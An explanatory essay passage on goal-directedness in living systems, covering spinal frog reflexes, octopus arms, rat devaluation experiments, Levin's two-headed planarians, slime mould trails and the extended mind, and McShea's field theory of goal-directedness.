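This is an average of the two equilibrium points, weighted by stiffness. If the fields are equally stiff, the leg settles halfway between the two postures, so a few stored fields could produce many postures. The same formula suggests how one field can produce a smooth movement. Giszter and colleagues found that the field from a single spot kept the same equilibrium point while its strength changed over time. As the field grows stronger relative to the resting leg's forces, the combined equilibrium moves from the resting posture towards the new one.

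The spinal cord counts as a goal-setting part if the goal is a posture. Bizzi and colleagues found at least four regions with different types of force field, so moving the electrode between regions changes where the leg settles. The muscles alone would rarely produce a suitable field. In a simulation of 20,000 random combinations of activity in eleven leg muscles, only 8.4 per cent had an equilibrium point within the area tested.

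But cutting the leg's sensory nerves left the pattern of forces much the same, so the cord does not need to compare the leg's position with a target. Muscles are springy, and a suitable balance of muscle activity is enough to pull the leg towards one posture. The leg is like a marble in a bowl whose shape the cord controls. Okasha suggests that some goal-directed behaviour depends on an inner state that represents the goal, which the system compares with its present state to correct the difference. A force field brings the leg to an end state without that comparison. The cord could store just a set of ratios between muscles, which corresponds to a posture only when it acts through a frog's leg.

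Reaching a posture is also a different goal from cleaning the skin. If the foot reaches the field's equilibrium point and the acid is still on the skin, the leg has reached the posture but the wipe has failed.

### An octopus arm without its octopus

An octopus arm is harder to control than a frog's leg because it has no fixed joints and can bend anywhere. To reach for something, the octopus sends a bend along the arm from base to tip. In *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program* (2001), Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues cut the connection between arm and brain, then stimulated the arm by touch or electricity. The arm extended almost exactly as it normally does.

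The arm therefore contains the circuits for extending, but reaching for a crab also requires a direction. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* estimates that the brain needs to control only three or four variables, two of which set the direction of the arm's base. On this account, the brain specifies where to reach and the arm's circuits generate most of the movement. A severed arm that extends towards nothing in particular shows that the arm stores the movement, but gives no reason to think it also stores the target.

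Even without the brain, an octopus arm can respond in some ways to what it touches. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes experiments in which amputated arms accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in bitter quinine. Yet octopuses that had lost the upper part of the brain but kept the lower part could no longer reject objects. The lower part inhibits rejection, and a region of the upper part normally counteracts that inhibition. A detached arm may do something that it can't do when attached to a damaged brain, so experiments on isolated parts are an unreliable guide to which part controls the whole animal.

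### A stricter test

Psychologists who study animal learning use "goal-directed" in a narrower sense, for which Dickinson proposed two criteria. The first is his test of whether a rat stops working for a reward that has lost its value. The second is that the action must also change when the outcome no longer depends on it.

In a 1981 experiment on the first criterion, Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then made some of the rats averse to the first food, by following it with illness, and others averse to the second. When they returned the rats to the lever and delivered no food, the rats averse to the first food pressed less than those averse to the second.

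The design rules out simpler explanations. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't account for the difference. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they remembered about the lever with their new dislike of the food. If the sight of the lever had triggered pressing by itself, both groups should have pressed equally. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a version without illness, in which mice filled up on one flavour of liquid food before the test. Mice with limited training pressed less if it was the flavour they had worked for than if it was another.

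For the second criterion, *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which an animal that has been pressing a lever for food starts to get the food whether or not it presses. The food is as good as before, but pressing no longer affects whether it arrives, and the animal presses less.

Long training can remove this sensitivity. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reports that researchers have repeatedly found that both animals and humans respond to a loss of value after moderate training but not after extensive training. The usual interpretation is that the action has become a habit, which the animal performs without the outcome in mind. But the rats in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* were insensitive to devaluation after two and eight sessions, sensitive after sixteen, and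 insensitive again after thirty-one. The early and late stages also differed from each other. When the experimenters offered a second, unfamiliar lever, only the rats with long training reliably told the two levers apart. Failing the devaluation test is therefore not enough to show that an animal has formed a habit.

### Could a spinal frog pass?

The outcome of wiping is relief from the acid. Rinsing the acid off would stop the wiping, but it would remove both the trigger and the reason to respond, so a fair test has to leave the acid on the skin and change the value of getting rid of it. An experimenter could repeatedly rinse off the acid and follow each rinse with a worse irritant somewhere else. If the frog later wiped less the first time the acid returned, before any wipe had led to the worse irritant, this would be some evidence that the value of the outcome affects the action.

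It is easier to test whether the frog responds to the consequences of its wiping. The experimenter could reapply acid after every wipe with the left foot but leave the skin clean after a wipe with the right. If the frog came to favour its right foot, and changed back when the rule was reversed, it would be responding to those consequences. Pflüger's amputation doesn't show this, because losing a foot changes the signals that reach the spinal cord, and continued irritation might activate the other leg without any learning.

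A spinal cord may be capable of this kind of learning. In the 1990s James Grau and colleagues shocked the hind leg of rats with severed cords whenever the leg was extended, and the rats learned to keep it bent. Rats that received the same shocks regardless of the leg's position did not. This nearly meets the second criterion, but it doesn't show whether a cord can adjust its behavior when the value of an outcome changes, as the rats at the lever did.

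Okasha points out that psychologists use "goal-directed" in a different sense from Nagel and Mayr. Nagel and Mayr count an insect flying towards a light as goal-directed, while psychologists often use it as an example of the instinctive behaviour they want to exclude. Okasha also thinks the second criterion is too strict even for goals that an animal represents mentally, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn which of its actions causes which reward. He would ask instead whether the behaviour is so flexible and complex that we can't feasibly explain it without such states. Wiping probably fails this test too, since reflexes and force fields explain much of it.

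The strict test is better treated as a test for one kind of goal than as a definition of goals in general. A rat that has pressed a lever for months may fail it, yet would probably still go to the lever if placed in a different corner of the cage. The test still helps predict which interventions will work. Spoiling a moderately trained rat's taste for the food may be enough to stop it from pressing. Stopping an overtrained rat, and probably a spinal frog, would require changing the stimulus or the circuit that responds to it.

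## Flatworms that regrow two heads without a change in their genes

Planarians are freshwater flatworms, often about a centimetre long, that can regrow almost any part of the body. If an experimenter cuts off a worm's head and tail, the trunk grows a new head at the front wound and a new tail at the rear one, and stops growing when the worm has its usual shape. The shape at which growth normally stops is called the target morphology. According to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration*, experimenters have tried almost every conceivable cut, and most led to a complete worm.

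Rebuilding one body from so many different fragments is much more impressive than a frog's leg settling into a posture. Michael Levin and his colleagues at Tufts University have produced worms that grow a head at both ends every time someone cuts them, apparently without any change in their genes. This challenges the natural assumption that a worm's genes fix its shape.

### Voltage and the choice between head and tail

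A cut across the middle of a worm separates neighbouring cells, and those on one side then help build a head while those on the other help build a tail. Because these cells are so similar, they must depend on some signal about where they are. Nogi and Levin (2005) suggested that the signal comes from the far end of the fragment, so that a wound connected to a remaining tail forms a head. They thought it might travel through gap junctions, channels that join neighbouring cells and let ions and small molecules pass between them.

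Gap junctions also affect membrane voltage, the electrical difference between the inside and outside of a cell. The inside is normally negative. A cell is depolarised when it is less negative than usual and hyperpolarised when it is more negative. Because ions carry charge, cells joined by gap junctions tend towards the same voltage, and blocking the junctions divides the tissue into smaller patches with different voltages.

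Planarian surface cells are more depolarised at the head than at the tail. *A chemical genetics approach reveals H,K-ATPase-mediated membrane voltage is required* (2011) reports that depolarisation drives head formation even at rear-facing wounds. It also reports that planarians need the depolarisation produced by the H,K-ATPase ion pump to switch on head genes and form a brain.

Most biologists explain the same choice with Wnt signalling, a chemical pathway that specifies the rear of the body in nearly all animals. It works through a protein called β-catenin. When researchers suppress β-catenin in a planarian, a head grows where the tail should be.

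### The octanol experiment

In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off *Dugesia japonica* planarians, all from one clone. Within half an hour they put the trunks in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. After two or three days they moved the trunks to plain spring water, then examined them on day 21. Of nearly 600 trunks, 25 per cent had grown two heads and 72 per cent looked normal. The rest had no eyes and no clear front or rear.

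The drug had changed even the worms that looked normal. Durant and colleagues cut these worms again in plain water, as long as eight weeks after the first operation, and 23 per cent of them grew two heads. Octanol washes out of the tissue within a day, and untreated trunks of this size never grow two heads. Durant and colleagues call the normal-looking worms "cryptic", because only another cut reveals that they have changed.

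| Worm before the cut | Treatment after the cut | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never treated | Octanol | 25% two-headed |
| Cryptic | Water | 23% two-headed |
| Cryptic | Octanol again | 24.5% two-headed |
| Cryptic | SCH-28080, which hyperpolarises cells | 1% two-headed |
| Two-headed | Water | 100% two-headed |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 34% one-headed |

A cryptic worm therefore has about a one in four chance of growing two heads at each cut, and a two-headed worm never returns to one head without treatment. If the chance stays the same, the share of cryptic worms that still have one head after n cuts is (3/4)ⁿ, which is 42 per cent after three cuts and 24 per cent after five. Neighbouring pieces of the same animal can turn out differently, so the outcome isn't settled in advance for the whole worm.

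### What changed inside the worms

The paper's main text reports no DNA sequencing, so the evidence that the genes stayed the same is indirect. The worms came from one clone, and Durant and colleagues cite earlier work indicating that octanol does not cause mutations. But coming from one clone is weaker evidence in planarians than in most animals. Levin (2024) points out in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* that planarians reproduce by splitting and regrowing, so mutations accumulate and cells within one worm can have different numbers of chromosomes.

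A mutation is still an unlikely explanation, because it would have to arise within days in a large share of the treated worms, and a drug that changes voltage would have to undo it. A lasting change in which genes are active is harder to exclude, because it needs no change in the DNA sequence. Durant and colleagues looked for such a change where it seemed likely. In cryptic worms, three markers of mature head tissue were active only at the front, as was *ndk*, one of the first genes to become active in a new head. A tail gene, *frizzled-T*, had its normal pattern, and dividing stem cells were in the tail as usual. But these tests covered only a few genes, and the researchers accept that others might differ.

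Cryptic worms did differ from normal worms in voltage. Durant and colleagues soaked worms in a dye that glows more brightly in depolarised cells, then photographed them. Normal worms had a depolarised head and a more hyperpolarised tail, while cryptic worms also had a depolarised patch near the tail. The researchers then cut the same worms. Before the cut, every cryptic worm that later grew two heads had a more depolarised tail than the normal worm paired with it.

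This comparison focused on the worms that later grew two heads, so it does not show whether the patch predicts how many heads an individual worm will grow. The cryptic worms that grew one head may have had the same patch. The dye shows only the outermost cell layers, to a depth of about a twentieth of a millimetre.

The drug experiment is better evidence that voltage matters. Durant and colleagues cut the heads off two-headed worms and treated the trunks with SCH-28080, which blocks the ion pump involved in depolarisation. About a third regrew as ordinary one-headed worms and stayed that way through at least four more rounds of cutting. All the worms given only the solvent regrew two heads. A drug can have side effects, but suppressing the pump's gene also hyperpolarises the tissue.

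The voltage pattern counts as a goal-setting part because the treated worms stopped growing at a different shape and returned to that shape after later cuts, rather than just regrowing more slowly or less accurately. The genes still matter, because they code for the pumps and channels and limit what the tissue can build. But two worms with the same genes can rebuild different bodies, so knowing the genes is not enough to predict which body a worm will rebuild.

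### A stored body plan or a switch

Levin interprets these results as a change to a memory. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* treats the target morphology as a set point that experience can rewrite while the cells stay the same. It compares the worms to deer, which shed their antlers each year but, after a wound to one, grow an extra branch at the same place in later years. Levin argues that an engineer working on a system with a set point needs to know where the set point is stored and how the system interprets it, and can then change it and let the tissue build the new shape.

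On a plainer reading, cells at the rear wound have a circuit with two stable states, one for a head and one for a tail, and both voltage and Wnt signalling can push it from one to the other. Such a circuit can stay in either state indefinitely without storing any description of a body. A standard equation for a two-state switch is

dx/dt = x − x³

Here x might stand for how head-like the tissue is. The value stops changing at 1 (a head) and at −1 (a tail). It also stops at 0, but any small push from there sends it towards 1 or −1. So if a temporary disturbance moves x from −1 to just above 0, x rises to 1 and stays there after the disturbance ends.

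A switch can also hold its state, so two-headed worms staying two-headed does not favour the memory reading. The success of SCH-28080 does not favour it either, because the drug could push the switch back.

Cryptic worms fit neither reading well. A switch with only a head state and a tail state cannot have a third lasting condition in which the outcome is uncertain. But a memory of a particular body should lead to that body, and cryptic worms produce two different bodies in a steady ratio. In Durant and colleagues' model, a signal travelling from front to rear normally makes a tail at the rear wound almost certain. Octanol interrupts the signal and leaves the new tail depolarised, which keeps the signal from recovering. At the next cut, head and tail formation compete on more equal terms. If the model is right, a cryptic worm has lost the bias that made its normal shape reliable and has not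 acquired a new target.

Two other experiments count against a switch that depends on Wnt signalling alone. Durant and colleagues left trunks in water for two days, by which time *frizzled-T*, which codes for a Wnt receptor, was active at the rear. They then applied octanol for three days. The tail marker disappeared in three of ten worms and weakened in another three. In an earlier experiment, SCH-28080 prevented extra heads even when researchers had suppressed β-catenin. Unless some β-catenin remained, the drug must act on a later step or by a separate route. Both results suggest that the circuit has an electrical component, but they don't show that it stores a body plan.

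The circuit probably has other inputs too. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes drugs that interfere with serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine and can produce either two-headed or headless worms. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) built a computer model of head and tail formation, and their tests of its predictions indicated that the nervous system helps to determine which end becomes the head and which becomes the tail. Many different treatments lead to the same few body forms, as one would expect if the circuit acts as a switch.

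Separating the two readings requires outcomes that differ in more than the number of heads. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* describes an experiment with such outcomes in another planarian, *Girardia dorotocephala*, which has a pointed head. After decapitation and treatment with octanol, some worms grew heads like those of three other species. The shape of the brain and the distribution of stem cells changed as well. A switch between head and tail can't explain this variety. However, the worms later remodelled their heads back to the form normal for their own species. The drug had changed what they built first, but apparently not their target morphology.

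The evidence for a rewritable memory would be stronger if experimenters could choose a new shape in advance, such as another species' head, and make it return after every cut. *Collective intelligence* proposes a different test, replacing half of a planarian's stem cells with those of another species and then removing its head. The new head might match one species, fall between the two, or keep changing as each set of cells remodels it, and no existing model predicts which. If the head consistently matched the species of the remaining body, whatever the proportion of foreign stem cells, that would suggest the body holds information about head shape that guides the stem cells.

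The evidence for cryptic worms comes from Levin's laboratory, but work elsewhere supports the broader claim that electrical conditions affect regeneration. *Bioelectrical control of axial regeneration in planaria flatworms* (Rajnicek, Ihalainen and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Aberdeen, describes an experiment in which trunks of *D. japonica* were exposed to an electric field for an hour. When the field opposed the worm's own voltage gradient, all the surviving trunks had eyes by day 8, two days later than the controls, and some eyes grew in the wrong place. Only 60 per cent of these trunks survived, compared with 93 per cent of the others, so general damage may explain part of the delay. The experiment did not test for two heads or for a hidden change that later cuts would reveal.

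Like drugs and electric fields, the timing of cuts can alter what a fragment becomes. Kurabuchi and Kishida (1992), in *Effect of Delay in Anterior or Posterior Amputation on Regeneration*, cut short pieces from *D. japonica*. All the pieces became normal worms when the front and rear cuts were made at the same time, but the results changed when one cut came later. A switch can easily explain this, because the first wound has time to start forming a head or tail before the second exists.

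### Tadpole faces that correct themselves

In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Levin and a colleague reported on tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis* whose faces had developed abnormally after the researchers interfered with a proton pump. They compared the positions of facial features as the tadpoles grew and found that some defects became less severe, or disappeared, before metamorphosis. *Bioelectric networks* describes how the misplaced organs took unusual paths, and travelled different distances, to reach their normal arrangement in the frog's face.

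The tadpoles' eyes started in the wrong place but ended up in the right one, so development does not simply move each organ a fixed distance in a fixed direction. This correction is good evidence of plasticity, but it does not show that the animal stores a map of a face. An eye might stop moving because of its contact with neighbouring tissues, without any record of the whole arrangement. Researchers could test this by displacing those tissues and seeing whether the eye settles beside them or returns to its usual place in the head.

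*Bioelectric networks* gives a comparable example from newts. When a newt's cells are abnormally large, fewer of them make up each kidney tubule, and the tubule stays the same size. When the cells are larger still, individual cells bend around themselves to form the tubule. The tubule's size stays the same even though the mechanism that produces it changes, and we could not predict this from an account of only one of the mechanisms.

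Tadpoles do not correct every defect. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, from 2025, examines facial abnormalities that persist, and notes that earlier work left unclear how a tadpole detects a defect. Correction, when it happens, does not depend on thyroid hormone, which drives metamorphosis, so it is not just metamorphosis starting early. It may be part of ordinary growth, since facial cartilage also becomes less variable in untreated tadpoles as they approach metamorphosis.

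The flatworm experiments changed the final shape, while the tadpole experiments changed the starting point and left the final shape largely the same. The tadpole experiments therefore show how robustly an embryo reaches its target, but provide little evidence about where that target is set.

### Heads that survive barium

Planarians can also rebuild the same shape under conditions that destroyed the original. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, put worms in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium out of cells. The worms' heads disintegrated, but while still in the solution they grew new heads that barium did not harm.

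The 2019 experiment pooled tissue from several worms, so it could not show whether individual worms adapted differently. It also did not separate the effects of barium from those of growing a new head. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) addressed both problems in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*. They kept 50 worms in separate dishes of barium chloride and, after 23 days, measured gene activity in 12 that had regrown their heads. They compared these 12 with untreated worms and with worms that had recently regrown from tail pieces in plain water.

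Of 39,721 genes, 132 differed in activity between the barium worms and the untreated ones, while 1,853 differed between the worms regrown from tails and the untreated ones. Only 42 genes were on both lists, so 90 changed with barium but not with ordinary regrowth. Several of the genes that became more active help move ions across membranes. Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar patterns of gene activity. The other two differed from them, but two worms are too few to establish a second kind of solution. Living in a group made almost no difference.

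These worms persisted toward the same anatomical goal under a severe disturbance, while the activity of some of their genes changed. Levin's group describes this as finding a solution among an enormous number of possible patterns of gene activity, but the data don't show a search. Some worms died, and the researchers measured only worms that had already recovered. The worms may have tried several responses, or used an existing response to poisons or disturbed ion levels. The larger group of ten had more activity than the other two in genes for coping with heavy metals such as copper and cadmium, which fits the second possibility. Any figure for the efficiency of the worms' search assumes that there was one. Sampling worms at many points during recovery, including those that fail, would show more clearly what happens.

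### Staying alive and taking shape

Mossio and Bich argue that an organism's goal is to maintain its own organisation. In *Autonomy and Development*, Rama argues that this account works for physiology, which maintains an existing organisation, but not for development, which replaces one organisation with another. For example, an early embryo changes from a solid ball of cells, the morula, into a hollow one, the blastula. What the morula needs to stay alive doesn't explain why it should become a blastula.

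Two-headed planarians illustrate Rama's point well, because they survive for months and reproduce by splitting, as one-headed worms do. The need to stay alive can explain why a trunk heals its wounds, but it does not determine how many heads the trunk grows. Conversely, the barium worms' cells had to regulate ions differently to survive, yet the heads they built had the usual shape.

Rama also thinks that different causes matter in the two cases. An enzyme helps to maintain a cell by making a reaction run efficiently. To explain development, we need causes with specificity, meaning that intervening on them changes which outcome occurs. Specificity is close to the definition of a goal-setting part. It can be measured by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the cause reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

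The results for SCH-28080 let us roughly estimate the amount of control. Suppose that, after cutting, half of a group of two-headed worms receive the drug and the other half receive only the solvent. About 17 per cent of the whole group will then grow one head. Our uncertainty about whether a given worm will do so is 0.66 bits, which falls to an average of 0.46 bits once we know which treatment it received. The drug therefore provides about 0.2 bits of control, compared with a full bit for a treatment that always restored one head. This figure applies only to this drug at this dose, and a more precise way of setting the voltage might give more control.

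Regeneration does not fit neatly on either side of Rama's distinction. When an ordinary worm regrows its head, it restores an organisation that it had before the cut, so the process looks like maintenance on a slower timescale. A cryptic worm looks the same as an ordinary one until it is cut, but then it grows a second head, which it never had before.

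## A slime mould that keeps its memory outside its body

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* lives on damp logs and leaf litter, where it crawls in search of food. It is a single cell with many nuclei and no nerves, and according to *Substrate composition directs slime molds behavior* it can grow to cover several square metres. As it crawls it leaves a trail of slime, and it later avoids ground that has slime on it. The trail records where the cell has been, but unlike the voltage pattern in a flatworm, it lies outside the body, so it is unclear whether the system that seeks food is the cell alone or the cell together with its trail.

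### The shortest path through a maze

In its crawling stage, called a plasmodium, the slime mould's body is a network of tubes. *The role of noise in self-organized decision making* describes how the tube walls contract about once every two minutes, pushing the fluid inside back and forth. *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments* (Reid, Latty and colleagues, 2012) explains that near food the contractions speed up and the membrane slackens, so fluid flows towards the food and the cell advances. Light and salt have the opposite effect. Each part of the cell influences the rhythm of its neighbours, and no part controls the whole.

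Tubes also thicken where more fluid flows through them. *Thoughts from the forest floor* attributes some of this thickening to a substance that the cell releases near food. The substance softens the tube walls, which helps the flow carry it further, and tubes near the food grow while more distant ones shrink.

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let a plasmodium fill a maze that had food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes until a single thick tube joined the food by the shortest path. Nakagaki's group later published a model in which this happens without any part of the cell comparing the routes. In a simple version, two tubes of different lengths connect the same two pieces of food. The same pressure difference P drives fluid through both, so the flow through each is DP/L, where L is the tube's length and D is its capacity, which increases with its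 width. If flow builds capacity at a rate a, and capacity otherwise decays at a rate b, then

dD/dt = aDP/L − bD

Each tube grows, relative to its capacity, at the rate aP/L − b, which is always higher for the shorter tube. If the total flow stays constant, the pressure difference settles at a level just high enough to maintain the shorter tube but too low to maintain the longer one, which shrinks away.

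Reid and colleagues point out that the plasmodium doesn't need to remember where it has been in the maze, because it covers the whole maze before it withdraws from any part of it. A small plasmodium searching a larger area might need to remember where it has been.

### A trap and a trail

Reid and colleagues tested whether plasmodia avoid slime by giving 40 of them a choice between two strips of agar jelly, one clean and one with slime on it, with the same food at the end of each. Thirty-nine took the clean strip. When both strips had slime, the plasmodia crossed it and preferred neither side. *Memories without brains*, by the philosopher Matthew Sims, describes a follow-up experiment in which plasmodia also crossed slime to reach egg yolk, a particularly rich food. Slime therefore deters plasmodia but does not prevent them from crossing it, and a good enough reward can outweigh the deterrent.

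The main experiment used a U-shaped trap, a standard problem in robotics. A robot that always heads for its target drives into the open end of the U and stays there, because getting out means moving away from the target. Reid and colleagues put a tiny piece of plasmodium on one side of a dish and glucose on the other, with a U of plastic film between them. The glucose spread through the agar under the film and drew the plasmodium into the trap, but the plasmodium could not cross the dry plastic.

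Half the dishes had clean agar. The other half had agar coated in slime by another plasmodium, which had crawled over it for 48 hours. A plasmodium still left a trail on the coated agar, but the trail no longer stood out from the slime around it. The researchers also ran dishes without a trap, to check whether the coating made glucose harder to detect. The table gives the number of plasmodia that reached the glucose within 120 hours.

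| | Clean agar | Agar coated with slime |
|---|---|---|
| With the trap | 23 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Without the trap | 12 of 13 | 15 of 16 |

The coating made a difference only when the plasmodia had to escape a trap. It did not slow the plasmodia down, but those on coated agar travelled further and spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already covered. Physics Today's *Slime molds remember where they’ve been* (2012) reports that plasmodia on clean agar took an average of 57 hours to reach the food. The eight that succeeded on coated agar took significantly longer. Sims applies the tenfold difference to the time taken to reach the food, but this can't be right, since the experiment ended at 120 hours, only about twice the average on clean agar.

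The trail makes the plasmodium more likely to move onto new ground, but contains no information about where the food is. This tendency and the plasmodium's attraction to the glucose are usually enough to get it around the wall. Biologists call coordination through marks left in the surroundings stigmergy, and the best-known example is the scent trails of ants. The mark left by one action influences a later action, by the same individual or another, so no individual has to hold a plan or give instructions.

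### Is the trail part of the system?

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that things outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. They imagine a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and sets off. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address instead. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was at that address even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook plays the role that memory plays for her. They argue that if we would call a process cognitive when it happens inside the head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside. Not every useful object qualifies, but Otto's notebook does because he always carries it, can consult it easily,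 and trusts what he finds there.

If a robot used an internal list of the places it had visited to avoid returning to them, most people would say it had a spatial memory. The slime trail serves the same function. Sims and Kiverstein (2021), in *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind*, accordingly argue that the slime mould's use of its trail is a case of extended cognition. The trail also meets something like the conditions for counting Otto's notebook as part of his memory, since it is present wherever the plasmodium might retrace its path, and the plasmodium responds to it directly.

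Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have objected since 2001 that this kind of argument confuses affecting a process with being part of it. The kidneys can filter blood only because the heart pumps it to them, but the filtering happens in the kidneys. Similarly, Otto's notebook might affect his thinking without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa think that anyone who wants to extend cognition beyond the body must first explain what makes a process cognitive. On their view, cognition involves representations whose meaning doesn't depend on convention. The words in a notebook don't qualify because they have meaning only through how people use them.

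This last point counts more against the notebook than against the slime, because the slime is a sign of explored ground whether or not anyone agrees to treat it as one. But the general objection applies to both. The plastic wall also affects the plasmodium's route, and nobody would call the wall part of its memory.

The trail differs from the wall because the plasmodium makes it, and its shape depends on what the plasmodium has done. Clark thinks such self-made inputs deserve special treatment. He compares them to the exhaust of a turbocharged engine, which drives a pump that forces more air into the engine. It would be odd to exclude the exhaust from the mechanism merely because it is also an input. The philosopher Michael Wheeler offers a reply for Clark's opponents, who can accept that such a loop is a real mechanism that improves thinking but still hold that only some of its parts are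 cognitive. On this view, the trail is part of the slime mould's navigation system, whether or not it is part of a mind.

It is also debatable whether the trail is a memory. Sims's *Slime Mould and Philosophy* (2024) quotes a definition of biological memory as a change to an organism's internal structure, which would rule out the trail because it is outside the body. Another difficulty, which depends less on definitions, is that plasmodia respond to slime they did not make. The slime in the choice experiment came from other cultures of the same laboratory stock, so the 39 plasmodia avoided ground they had never visited. Sims replies that slime becomes a memory only when a plasmodium uses it, and that the memory then belongs to that plasmodium. But this means that a plasmodium can remember something that happened only to another one, and it may be simpler to call the slime a sign.

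We can say which system has the goal without settling either dispute. Coating the agar changed how often plasmodia got around the wall, but when there was no wall they went to the glucose as reliably as before. The trail therefore helps control the route but doesn't set the destination, which depends on what the cell's receptors detect. This is a good reason to attribute the goal of reaching food to the cell alone. But to predict the cell's route, an observer also needs to know where the slime is, because two identical plasmodia in the same corner of the trap may go different ways if the slime around them differs.

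### McShea's field theory

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, gives the surroundings a much larger role. Since 2012, and more recently with Gunnar Babcock, he has argued that goal-directed things typically move inside a larger structure that directs them. He calls this structure a field, and the proposal is known as field theory.

Babcock and McShea's *An externalist teleology* (2021) includes the example of a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship. The sound spreads through the water in all directions, so the torpedo can find the ship from any starting point within range. This accounts for plasticity. If a current drags the torpedo off course, the sound still surrounds it, so it can correct its heading. This accounts for persistence. The torpedo needs its electronics and rudder, but these contain no information about where the ship is. Babcock and McShea therefore distinguish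 mechanism, which the torpedo's parts provide, from guidance, which comes from the sound field.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also explained torpedoes' behaviour by signals from the target. Field theory is more flexible because the field doesn't have to come from the goal. Babcock and McShea's *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (2023) discusses sea turtles that use the Earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where they hatched. The beach doesn't produce that field, so field theory avoids the problem that the salmon's dried-up stream posed for the feedback account.

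Experimenters can test for guidance by removing the field. A dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung moves away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* describes an experiment in which researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, and the beetles lost their way. This shows that the beetles need light from the sky, but not that the light guides them, since damage to their brains would presumably disorient them too. A better test is to move the light, because a beetle that turns with it must be taking its direction from it.

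The trapped slime mould is an awkward case for the theory. Glucose surrounds the plasmodium wherever it goes, but following the glucose leads it into a dead end. To escape, it has to move away from the food for a while, and the trail helps it do so. Babcock and McShea could call the trail a second field, since they count any larger physical structure that contains the thing it directs. But the plasmodium made the trail itself and seems to detect it only on contact. If the trail counts as a field, part of the plasmodium's guidance comes from its own past movements.

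Their definition is deliberately broad. They describe the Arctic's vast mosquito population as a field that drives caribou herds towards places with fewer insects. They even count a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl as minimally goal-directed, though Nagel tried to exclude such cases. They answer the objection that "field" is too broad by arguing that "mechanism" is just as broad and scientists still find it useful.

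### When the direction seems to come from inside

Field theory faces a harder test when the surroundings stay the same and something inside the organism changes. Babcock and McShea imagine an organism that moves towards light when young and away from it when older, because a gene has switched from one state to another. The gene seems to direct the organism. They reply that the example combines two systems. Light directs the organism's movement at both ages, since without it the organism could not tell which way to move. If the gene's switching is also goal-directed, they expect something larger than the gene to direct it, such as a chemical gradient across the surrounding tissue.

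This answer explains how the organism finds its way, but not why it goes to one place rather than another. Switching the gene reverses the destination, so the gene is a goal-setting part. Whatever switched the gene explains only how the organism came to have its present goal. Similarly, two turtles from different beaches can swim through the same magnetic field and head for different places, so the difference must come from the turtles themselves.

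Human intentions also seem to come from inside. Someone sets out to buy bread, can't find the car keys, talks to a friend on the phone for twenty minutes and then goes to the bakery after all. Babcock and McShea follow David Hume in separating wants from the reasoning that works out how to satisfy them. They suggest that a want is a large, slowly changing brain state that surrounds the processes behind thought and action and keeps bringing them back to the errand. The want is inside the person but outside the thoughts it guides. It is also surrounded by larger fields, such as the smell from the bakery or a newspaper advertisement.

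"External" in field theory therefore means outside the thing guided, but not necessarily outside the organism. This makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any source of direction inside an organism is outside some smaller part of it. The requirement that the field physically contain what it guides is easier to test. Babcock and McShea cite research finding that emotion is spread across wide brain networks, which fits their proposal, but they acknowledge that little is known about how wants produce actions. If neuroscientists traced a lasting intention to a small cluster of neurons that steered activity elsewhere in the brain, the intention would be guiding processes it did not surround.

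## The proposal that cells, tissues and bodies are all agents with goals

Babcock and McShea explain goal-directed behaviour by something larger that surrounds and guides the system. Michael Levin, whose laboratory produced the two-headed flatworms, instead thinks that molecular networks, cells, tissues and organs all pursue their own goals, and that an animal's goals grow out of these. He set out this view in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (TAME).

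TAME belongs to basal cognition, a movement that studies learning, memory and decision-making in cells, tissues and organisms without brains. Pamela Lyon, one of the movement's leading figures, defines cognition as the mechanisms an organism uses to become familiar with its surroundings, value parts of them and deal with them productively, so that it can survive, grow and reproduce. Chis-Ciure and Levin adopt this definition in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*. It doesn't require neurons, so *E. coli* qualifies by swimming toward higher concentrations of food. Levin extends the idea to robots, software and hybrids of living and engineered parts.

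### Agents made of agents

Levin uses the term multiscale competency to describe how bodies are built, with each scale solving problems of its own. One advantage is that the larger system doesn't have to control every detail. A trainer can teach a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts without knowing anything about its neurons, because the pigeon does the learning. Levin thinks tissues rely on their cells in much the same way.

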